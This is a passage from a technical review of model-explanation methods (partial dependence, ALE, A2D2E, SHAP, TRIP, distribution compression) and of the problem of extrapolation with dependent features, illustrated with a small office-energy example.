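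When the office features are scaled to the same spread, two pairs of days have the lowest squared MMD from the full table, at 0.06: A with D, and B with E. The pair A and E has the highest, at 0.24, and leaves out every day with short running hours. The PD value at 20 degrees is 10 kWh over all five days, 12 kWh over A and D, and 18 kWh over A and E.

Checking every subset is impossible for a real dataset, so the researchers use kernel thinning, which repeatedly splits the data into two similar halves and then improves the best candidate subset by swapping observations. The version they chose keeps about $\sqrt n$ of $n$ observations. It reduced 20,000 observations to 128 in less than a second, whereas computing Shapley values for 9,000 observations with a background sample of 128 took half an hour.

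They also proved that the error in an averaged prediction is at most a constant times the MMD between the subset and the full data. The next table shows how much compression reduced mean absolute error compared with random samples of the same size, for neural networks on five datasets. SAGE is an importance score that applies Shapley values to a model's loss.

| Dataset | Error reduction, Shapley values | Error reduction, SAGE |
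|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 21% | 40% |
| COMPAS | 45% | 39% |
| Synthetic normal data | 27% | 44% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 32% | 43% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 33% | 28% |

The explanations also varied about half as much from one repetition to the next. Random sampling often needed two to three times as many observations to reach the same error. Results were similar for effect curves from XGBoost models on 30 other datasets. Choosing cluster centres, a more obvious way to pick representative observations, gave no consistent improvement. Categorical features are still difficult to handle because the kernel depends on distances.

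All these errors measure how far an explanation differs from the one the same method gives on the full validation data. If that full-data explanation depends on impossible inputs, compression reproduces it more faithfully. Both office pairs with the lowest MMD include a day with eight running hours, so computing a PD curve still moves that day to 20 degrees. In Heiß and colleagues' correlated simulation, where sampling noise was a tiny part of the PD error, even perfect compression would have made no visible difference.

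### Choosing the evaluation points of an effect curve

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, treat the effect curve itself as a design problem. Up to a constant, they write PD and ALE in the same form:

$$\hat g_j(v)=\sum_{k\le k(v)}(z_k-z_{k-1})\,\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\hat\beta_{k,i}$$

For each bin $k$, the analyst chooses a set of observations $I_k$, estimates the model's slope $\hat\beta_{k,i}$ for each one, averages the slopes and multiplies by the bin width. PD and ALE both estimate each slope from two predictions, with the observation moved to one edge of the bin and then the other. They differ only in which observations they include in $I_k$.

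| Curve | Observations used for a bin | Evaluation points for each |
|---|---|---|
| PD | All | Two, at the bin's edges |
| ALE | Those in the bin | Two, at the bin's edges |
| A2D2E | Those in the bin | $2^p$ corners of a cube around the observation |

In the office data, PD sets the temperature of all five days to 10 and then 20 degrees, which gives an average slope of 0.2 kWh per degree. ALE changes the temperature only for day C and gives a slope of zero.

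A2D2E, the method that Chang and Chang propose, uses the same observations as ALE. Around each one it places a cube with edges of length $\delta$ and one dimension for each of the $p$ features. The slope for feature $j$ is

$$\hat\beta_{i}=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}\delta}\sum_{s\in\{-1,1\}^p}s_j\,f\!\left(x_i+\tfrac{\delta}{2}s\right)$$

where $s$ lists, for each feature, whether the corner is on the high side (1) or the low side (−1). The formula subtracts the average prediction on the low side of feature $j$ from the average on the high side, then divides by $\delta$.

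Day B has a temperature of 10 degrees and two running hours. A cube around it with edges of 2 has corners at 9 and 11 degrees and at one and three hours. At one and three hours, the predictions are 3.45 and 6.35 kWh for 9 degrees, and 3.55 and 6.65 kWh for 11 degrees. The averages for the two temperatures are 4.9 and 5.1 kWh, so the slope for temperature is 0.2/2 = 0.1 kWh per degree. The same four predictions give a slope of 1.5 kWh per running hour.

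The corners form a D-optimal design, meaning they estimate the coefficients of a local linear model as precisely as possible when each prediction has an independent random error. A trained model returns the same prediction every time for the same input, so its departures from a straight line are not random. The practical benefit more likely comes from averaging over many corners, which smooths out local bumps.

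The cube's corners can be farther from the data than the points ALE uses. Each corner is $\delta\sqrt p/2$ from the observation, whereas ALE moves an observation by at most one bin width. By default, $\delta$ equals the bin width, so the corners are closer than this maximum only when there are fewer than four features. With eight features, every corner is 1.4 bin widths away. Moving to a corner also changes the other features, which ALE leaves unchanged. A smaller $\delta$ solves this for smooth models, but in a decision tree a very small cube rarely contains a jump, and the slopes become noisy.

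Computation is the tighter limit. Eight features require 256 predictions per observation, and 20 require more than a million. An analyst can reuse the corners for every feature, so a full set of curves requires no more predictions than one curve. On 500 observations, A2D2E computed the curves for all features in 0.07 seconds when there were two features and 0.65 seconds when there were eight, compared with 0.06 and 0.22 seconds for ALE.

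### Simulations of A2D2E against ALE

The main simulations used six additive functions, for which PD and ALE have the same correct curves. Chang and Chang drew $x_1$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set every other feature equal to $x_1$ plus normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low dependence and 0.05 for high. Even the low setting has strong dependence, with a correlation of about 0.94 between $x_1$ and each other feature. The model was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training points. The table gives the root mean squared error of the curves, averaged over the features and 100 repetitions.

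| Function | PD, low | ALE, low | A2D2E, low | PD, high | ALE, high | A2D2E, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ (3 features) | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| $f_1$ (2 features) | 0.231 | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.277 | 0.211 | 0.196 |
| $f_2$ (4 features) | 0.293 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.352 | 0.337 | 0.297 |
| $f_3$ (4 features) | 0.172 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.206 |
| $f_4$ (4 features) | 1.723 | 1.466 | 1.327 | 1.902 | 1.604 | 1.518 |
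| $f_5$ (8 features) | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.222 |

A2D2E had a lower error than ALE in every row of the table. On average, its error was 12% lower with independent features, 17% lower with low dependence and 14% lower with high dependence. It was about 26% lower for the function with three features and 9% lower for the one with eight. These results don't support Chang and Chang's claims that A2D2E's advantage is largest under high correlation and grows with the number of features.

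Despite its reputation, PD had the lowest error for $f_3$ at both levels of dependence and for $f_2$ at the lower one. For $f_4$ under high dependence, PD and ALE both had larger errors than a flat line would have had (1.57), and A2D2E's error was only slightly smaller than that. Moving the evaluation points closer to the data can't correct for a model that hasn't learned the slopes there.

A2D2E made a much larger difference when bins were wide. On the function that Gkolemis and colleagues designed to produce large errors under extrapolation, a single bin gave an error of 80.0 for ALE and 3.1 for A2D2E. With 40 bins, both had an error of 5.0. DALE, which uses exact derivatives, matched A2D2E to within about 0.02 throughout. A2D2E therefore behaves much like DALE on smooth functions, but it also works for models without useful derivatives.

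For three functions with interactions, ALE and A2D2E were almost tied even under high dependence. ALE's errors were 0.173, 0.766 and 0.175, and A2D2E's were 0.173, 0.732 and 0.172. Chang and Chang concede that this comparison is not strictly fair, because they took the correct curves from independent features. As the bins and cubes shrink, A2D2E converges to the ALE curve, so Grömping's objection to mixing interactions into a single feature's curve also applies to A2D2E.

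### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it assumes | Main cost | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted points | An accurate density estimate | Many model runs with little weight | Extrapolation, at the price of more sampling noise |
| Copula-mapped points | A copula that fits the dependence | Fitting and inverting conditional distributions | Sampling noise, and extrapolation compared with an even cube |
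| Cluster-based Latin hypercube | Enough data in each cell, and independence between groups | k-means on a large sample | Sampling noise, and extrapolation compared with an even cube |
| Distribution compression | A kernel that suits the features | Usually seconds of computation | Sampling noise only |
| A2D2E | A nearly linear model within each small cube | $2^p$ predictions per observation | Noise in local slopes, and extrapolation from wide bins |

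The copula and cluster designs keep a model's evaluations near its training data only if the analyst uses their points unchanged. An analyst can do this when estimating an average prediction or fitting a surrogate. GLEAMS, for example, could train its piecewise-linear copy on cluster-based points instead of Sobol' points, so its cells would describe regions with data. Computing a PD curve or a marginal Shapley value from the same points replaces some of their feature values, which breaks the dependence again.

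Compression is safer to combine with ALE, but it shrinks the sample, and ALE needs enough observations in each bin. A compressed set of 128 observations leaves about three in each of 40 bins, so an analyst would need wider bins or a larger subset. ALE takes so little compute that using all the observations is usually better. Compression is more useful for Shapley values, which need many predictions for every background observation.

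## Detecting extrapolation and measuring how far explanations can be trusted

An analyst can check whether extrapolation is a serious problem for a particular model and dataset before switching to a more demanding method. Dependence between features is harmful only if it results in artificial points away from the training data and the model's predictions at those points change the explanation. The quickest checks use only the features, while more direct ones use the artificial points or the model's predictions.

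### Testing for nonlinear dependence

The ordinary correlation between temperature and running hours in the office data is zero, although the temperature determines the hours. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proposed a measure that avoids this failure. In the full population, the distance correlation of two features is zero only if they are independent. An analyst calculates it from a sample as follows:

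1. For every pair of observations $k$ and $l$, find the distance between their values of the first feature, $a_{kl}$, and of the second, $b_{kl}$.
2. From each distance, subtract the averages of its row and column and add the overall average. This gives $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$.
3. Average the products, $V^2_{ab} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}$, and calculate $V^2_{aa}$ and $V^2_{bb}$ in the same way.
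4. The distance correlation is the square root of $V^2_{ab}/\sqrt{V^2_{aa}V^2_{bb}}$.

For temperature and running hours, $V^2_{ab}$ is 8.96, $V^2_{aa}$ is 121.6 and $V^2_{bb}$ is 9.32, so the distance correlation is 0.52.

Five days are too few to draw a conclusion from a distance correlation of 0.52. There are 30 distinct ways to arrange the running hours over the five days, and 23 of them give a value at least that high. If each of the five days occurred 20 times, the distance correlation would still be 0.52, but shuffled data would typically give only about 0.13. An analyst should therefore compare the distance correlation with the values that shuffled data give. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* says that such permutation tests require a lot of computation, and compares them with a faster approximation based on the chi-squared distribution.

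The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Molnar and colleagues recommend, is similar but uses a kernel to measure similarity instead of using distances. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the squared quantity in step 3 is a special case of HSIC. *Differential Distance Correlation and Its Applications* (2025) warns that the performance of an HSIC test depends critically on the kernel.

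Different measures of dependence detect different patterns. In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) trained a neural network to recognise dependence from scatter plots, from the values of nineteen existing measures, or from both. In a large simulation, their approach detected real dependence more often overall than tests based on any of the nineteen measures. It applies to two continuous features at a time.

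Testing features in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and a third is yes exactly when the other two differ. Every pair is then independent, yet shuffling any one feature creates an impossible combination half the time. Distance correlation also works on groups of features, so an analyst can test each feature against all the others together.

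Dependence between features can be statistically significant but too weak to matter. With 10,000 observations, a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant, but shuffling one of two normal features with that correlation raises their mean squared Mahalanobis distance only from 2 to 2.005.

### Scoring the artificial points

A support score measures how unusual each artificial point is compared with the training data. The analyst calculates the same score for real observations that the model was not trained on and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. If about 1% of the artificial points exceed it, the score gives no sign of extrapolation. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one of them would put 35% of the artificial points above the threshold.

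The score can be a distance or an estimated density. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) uses a kernel density estimate to separate test points that resemble the training data from those that require extrapolation. In one of its datasets, the training points cluster in the centre of the plot and the extrapolation points lie farther out.

A poorly chosen score can rank an imaginary point as closer to the data than real observations. The imaginary office day at 20 degrees with eight running hours has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.4, while the real days A and E have 3.4. The distance to the nearest real observation works better for curved patterns, provided there are enough data. When 500 points lie on a circle of radius 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.013, but a point at the centre is 1 away from all of them.

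With many features, both kinds of score lose accuracy because even real observations are far apart. Support scores also do not take the model into account. For example, a linear regression fitted to data from a linear formula predicts well even at points that any score would flag.

### Marking the supported part of an ICE curve

A support score can also show which parts of an effect curve are reliable. Hooker and Mentch drew each ICE curve as a solid line over the values that were plausible given the observation's other features, and as a broken line elsewhere. They set the limits at two standard deviations in the Gaussian copula that generated their data.

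Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 on the normal scale and an observation is at the 93rd percentile of the second. The first feature then has a conditional mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.44 on that scale. The solid part of the curve would run from the 68th to the 99th percentile of the first feature, so the dashed part would cover the values of more than two thirds of the observations. With real data, an analyst has to estimate these limits, which is as difficult as building a conditional sampler.

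Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts could be strongly misleading. Like an M plot, the average would mix in the effects of correlated features.

Marking each observed value on the curves can also reveal extrapolation, without an estimate of the data's limits. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the quality ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH increased, then rose at higher pH. The marks showed that none of these wines had a pH in the range where the predicted rating rose. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the network had probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

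### Comparing predictions before and after a shuffle

The most direct check is to compare the distribution of the model's predictions before and after a shuffle, as Borgonovo and colleagues did with their Boston Housing regression. This doesn't require estimating how the features depend on one another, and calculating permutation importance already produces the predictions.

A long tail of extreme predictions after the shuffle is strong evidence of a problem, but its absence proves little. In the office example, the first shuffle of running hours gave predictions of 4, 14, 6, 22 and 2 kWh, all within the original range of 2 to 26, although none of the five artificial days matched a real one. A random forest always passes this check, because its predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes.

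### How TRIP tests for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc designed a formal test for random forests, called TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation). It is based on the distance between a point and its leaf community, the training points in the same leaf. For a forest of $t$ trees, the average leaf community distance of a point $x$ is

$$\mathrm{ALCD}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{x_\ell\in\mathcal L_i(x)}d(x,x_\ell)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}|\mathcal L_i(x)|}$$

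where $\mathcal L_i(x)$ is the leaf community in tree $i$ and $d$ is the distance between two points. Even a real observation has a distance above zero, so the test needs something to compare it with. Foote and Krizanc add a baseline feature of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is independent of everything else. The null hypothesis is that shuffling the feature under test gives the same distances, on average, as shuffling the baseline. The steps are:

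1. Add the baseline feature and train the forest.
2. Shuffle the feature under test and record the distance for each observation.
3. Restore that feature, shuffle the baseline and record the distances again.
4. Subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance for each observation, and average the differences. This average is the test statistic.
5. Swap the two distances at random within each observation, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
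6. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as extreme as the original one.

Suppose five observations have differences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, with an average of 0.5. Swapping an observation's two distances reverses the sign of its difference, so there are 32 possible sign patterns. Only two give an average of 0.5 or more, the original and the one in which all five differences are positive. The p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

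Foote and Krizanc tested the method on four kinds of simulated data, each with 500 observations and eight features. They generated each kind ten times and shuffled every feature 25 times. When only two features were correlated, at 0.75, the p-values for that pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The method also detected the sine and cosine features, whose correlation is zero.

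The third simulation used eight features with the same variance and the same coefficient in the formula. Six of them formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each block, and the other two were independent. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. The ordinary scores should have been equal, so the forest's ranking was wrong even by the ordinary definition. The test correctly identified the six correlated features.

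The fourth simulation lowered the correlation in one block to 0.25. The middle half of those p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7 or slightly above, too high to raise concern. But there was also little extrapolation to detect, because the formula for shuffled normal features gives a block of three a mean squared distance of 3.2 after a shuffle at this correlation, compared with 3 for real data. At a correlation of 0.75, the shuffled mean is 6.6.

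On real data, Foote and Krizanc trained a forest to identify the grape variety of 178 Italian wines from 13 measurements. Ordinary and conditional importance differed most for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol. These features had much lower p-values than features such as ash and malic acid, for which the two measures differed little.

### The limits of TRIP

The test fails with many features because distances between points become so similar that one displaced value is hard to detect. In simulations with 10 to 250 features and 50 to 150 observations, the p-values of dependent features rose as features were added. Other distance measures did not prevent this, and more observations helped only slightly.

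Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining features into a few components with sparse principal component analysis, which builds each component from a limited set of features. They reduced 150 simulated features in six correlated blocks to six components. The median p-values were then around 0.7, and ordinary and conditional importance largely agreed.

They also reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. Three of these had lower p-values, larger gaps between the two kinds of importance and stronger correlations with the other components. The test set had only 34 patients, so the p-values were not decisive. The importance scores describe groups of genes, so they can't show which gene within a group the model uses.

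Foote and Krizanc state the null hypothesis as an average difference of zero and say that the random swaps are then clearly valid, but swapping also requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically around zero. If the test were exact, the p-values of independent features would have a median of 0.5, but in the third simulation the median was above 0.75. The test may therefore be too conservative. The distances also depend on the features' units, so analysts should put all features on the same scale first.

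A low p-value shows that shuffling moves points away from their leaf communities, but it doesn't measure how much this changes the importance score. Foote and Krizanc judged the test by whether low p-values coincided with a gap between ordinary and conditional importance, but Zhu and Apley's formulas imply that part of this gap would exist without extrapolation. The test is most useful for quickly deciding whether to run a slower method.

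### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

None of these checks measures how well an explanation describes the model. One way to measure this is to predict the model's output from the explanation alone. *VINE* (2019), which groups ICE curves of similar shape, used an early version of this test on three datasets. Its grouped curves predicted the model's output better than PD curves did. On two of the datasets, individual ICE curves were barely better than PD curves, which the paper suggests may be due to extrapolation.

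Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, developed the idea into a general score. They turn an explanation into one curve $c_j$ per feature, shift each curve so that it averages zero, and add up the readings:

$$g(x)=\mu+\sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average prediction. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces on held-out data. A perfect copy scores 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Apart from setting the overall level, the method fits nothing, so a flexible second model can't make up for a bad explanation.

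PD and ALE already provide curves, but SHAP gives a separate value for each observation, so Selbæk and Hammer divide each feature's range into 20 bins and average the SHAP values in each bin. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each local slope by the feature's distance from its mean.

The next table applies the method to the five office days, with one bin for each distinct value. At eight running hours, for example, the SHAP curve averages the values of 6 kWh for day A and 10 kWh for day E.

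| Day | Model's prediction | Rebuilt from PD | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| E | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| $R^2$ | | 0.90 | 0.98 |

SHAP halves every error because Shapley values split the interaction equally between temperature and running hours. The temperature curve keeps its half, while the other half cancels out in the running-hours curve, which averages over days with the same hours.

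### Why summed PD curves are optimal under independence

Selbæk and Hammer prove that no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce a model better than the PD curves do, as long as the features are independent. The argument can be shortened as follows. Let $r=f-g$ be what the summed PD curves miss. Under independence, PD at a value equals the average prediction for observations with that value, and the other features' centred curves average zero there. The remainder therefore averages zero at every value of every feature:

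$$E[r\mid X_j]=0 \quad\text{for every } j$$

It follows that $r$ is uncorrelated with any function of a single feature, and with any sum of such functions. For any other additive function $a$, the difference $g-a$ is such a sum, so

$$E\big[(f-a)^2\big]=E\big[r^2\big]+E\big[(g-a)^2\big]\ge E\big[r^2\big]$$

The PD curves then miss only pure interaction, which no set of single-feature curves could show. SHAP has no advantage in this case, because the interaction's contribution averages out at each feature value, making the SHAP curves identical to the PD curves.

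The proof fails at its first step when features are dependent, because partial dependence (PD) no longer equals the average prediction at a given feature value. Other curves can then reproduce the model better, as SHAP does in the office example.

### Scores with and without dependence

The experiments used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 observations and nine synthetic designs with eight features each. Five designs had independent features and varied the strength of interactions. Three had correlations of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and the last was a regression task with a correlation of 0.20. On each dataset, Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, using 20 splits into training and test data.

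The table shows the average scores on the real datasets. The second column of scores uses one fitted multiplier per curve, which corrects the curve's scale but not its shape. For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve to destroy the information in it.

| Method | Curves unchanged | Curves rescaled | Heights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
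| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average. On the five designs with independent features, it scored 0.005 lower than PD and lost on all five, as the theorem predicts, and its score could not be distinguished from ALE's.

Much of the difference between the methods' scores on real data comes from the scale of their curves. Rescaling the curves reduces SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018 and raises LIME's score by more than 0.2, because LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its slopes.

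Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether averaging within bins could explain SHAP's lead. They binned the model's own predictions, without using an explanation method, and rescaled the resulting curves. These curves scored 0.781, below PD, ALE and SHAP. Binning alone therefore does not account for SHAP's lead, but SHAP may still gain from combining binning with Shapley values. In the office data, its advantage comes from averaging Shapley values over days that actually occurred.

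PD and ALE scored too closely to separate, although ALE was much more accurate in Heiß and colleagues' simulation with correlated features. That simulation measured each curve's error against the true function, whereas this score measures how well all the curves together reproduce the fitted model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that ALE benefits from staying near the data but does worse when features interact.

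### Rescaling as a check for dependence

Analysts can also use the theorem to check for dependence between features without modelling them. If the features are independent, rescaling the PD curves cannot improve the curves, apart from sampling noise, so a clear gain on held-out data is evidence that the features are dependent. The next table gives the gain on the synthetic designs as a percentage of the original $R^2$.

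| Correlation | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

The gain detects dependence but doesn't measure its strength. For random forests, the gain is no larger at a correlation of 0.85 than at 0.60, and it is negative under independence, so each type of model needs its own reference value. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that neural networks and support vector machines show larger gains because of how they extrapolate, but they did not test this directly. Anything else that gives a curve the wrong scale would also produce a gain.

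They estimate that leaving the curves unscaled reduces $R^2$ by 1% to 2% for correlations typical of real data. But their own results on real data suggest a much larger loss, since rescaling raised the average PD score by about 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805.

### The dataset they left out

Selbæk and Hammer removed one real dataset, magic_telescope, from the study. For its support vector machine, the predictions rebuilt from PD approximated the model's output far worse than the model's average prediction did. Since $R^2$ has no lower limit, this one result dominated every average that included it.

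They acknowledge that the exclusion weakens their argument, because their theory implies that PD can fail when features are dependent, and the excluded dataset was the clearest real example. They defend the decision by saying that they wanted to compare methods on average, and add that a study of severe PD failures should keep such datasets and report each model separately. The synthetic designs still show the failure at known correlations. But the PD average of 0.702 covers only the datasets where PD did not fail badly, so readers can't use it to judge how often such failures would occur in practice. Reporting medians would have limited the influence of one result without excluding it.

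### What a high score leaves open

The score tests an explanation on held-out observations, which come from the same region as the training data. It therefore measures how well the explanation agrees with the model in that region, but gives little information about the model's behaviour outside it. That behaviour can make a plot misrepresent the model.

An explanation can score highly while crediting the wrong features. Suppose a model's prediction is $x_1$, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, both standardised. An explanation that gives all the credit to $x_2$ reconstructs the prediction as $x_2$. The mean squared error is $2-2(0.9)=0.2$, so this wrong explanation scores 0.80, about the same as SHAP's average on the real datasets. If $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, the explanation would score 1.

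Describing interactions also doesn't raise an explanation's score, because the method adds up single-feature curves. The score doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation either. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

Selbæk and Hammer tested measures of explanation quality by adding noise to explanations or shuffling their curves, then checking how often each measure rated the undamaged version higher. Their own score did so 96.7% of the time and faithfulness correlation 98.0%, a difference too small to show that either is better. Two measures that give higher ratings to explanations concentrated on few features rated the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time. Unlike Selbæk and Hammer's score, faithfulness correlation runs the model on artificial points, because it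 replaces some of an observation's values with averages and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

Which score is more useful depends on the inputs an analyst cares about. In the office example, SHAP reproduces 98% of the variance in the predictions for the five real days, compared with 90% for PD. Over all 25 combinations of recorded temperature and recorded running hours, PD still reproduces 90%, but SHAP drops to 88%. A manager who wants to know how the model would respond to a faulty thermostat would do better with the PD curves.
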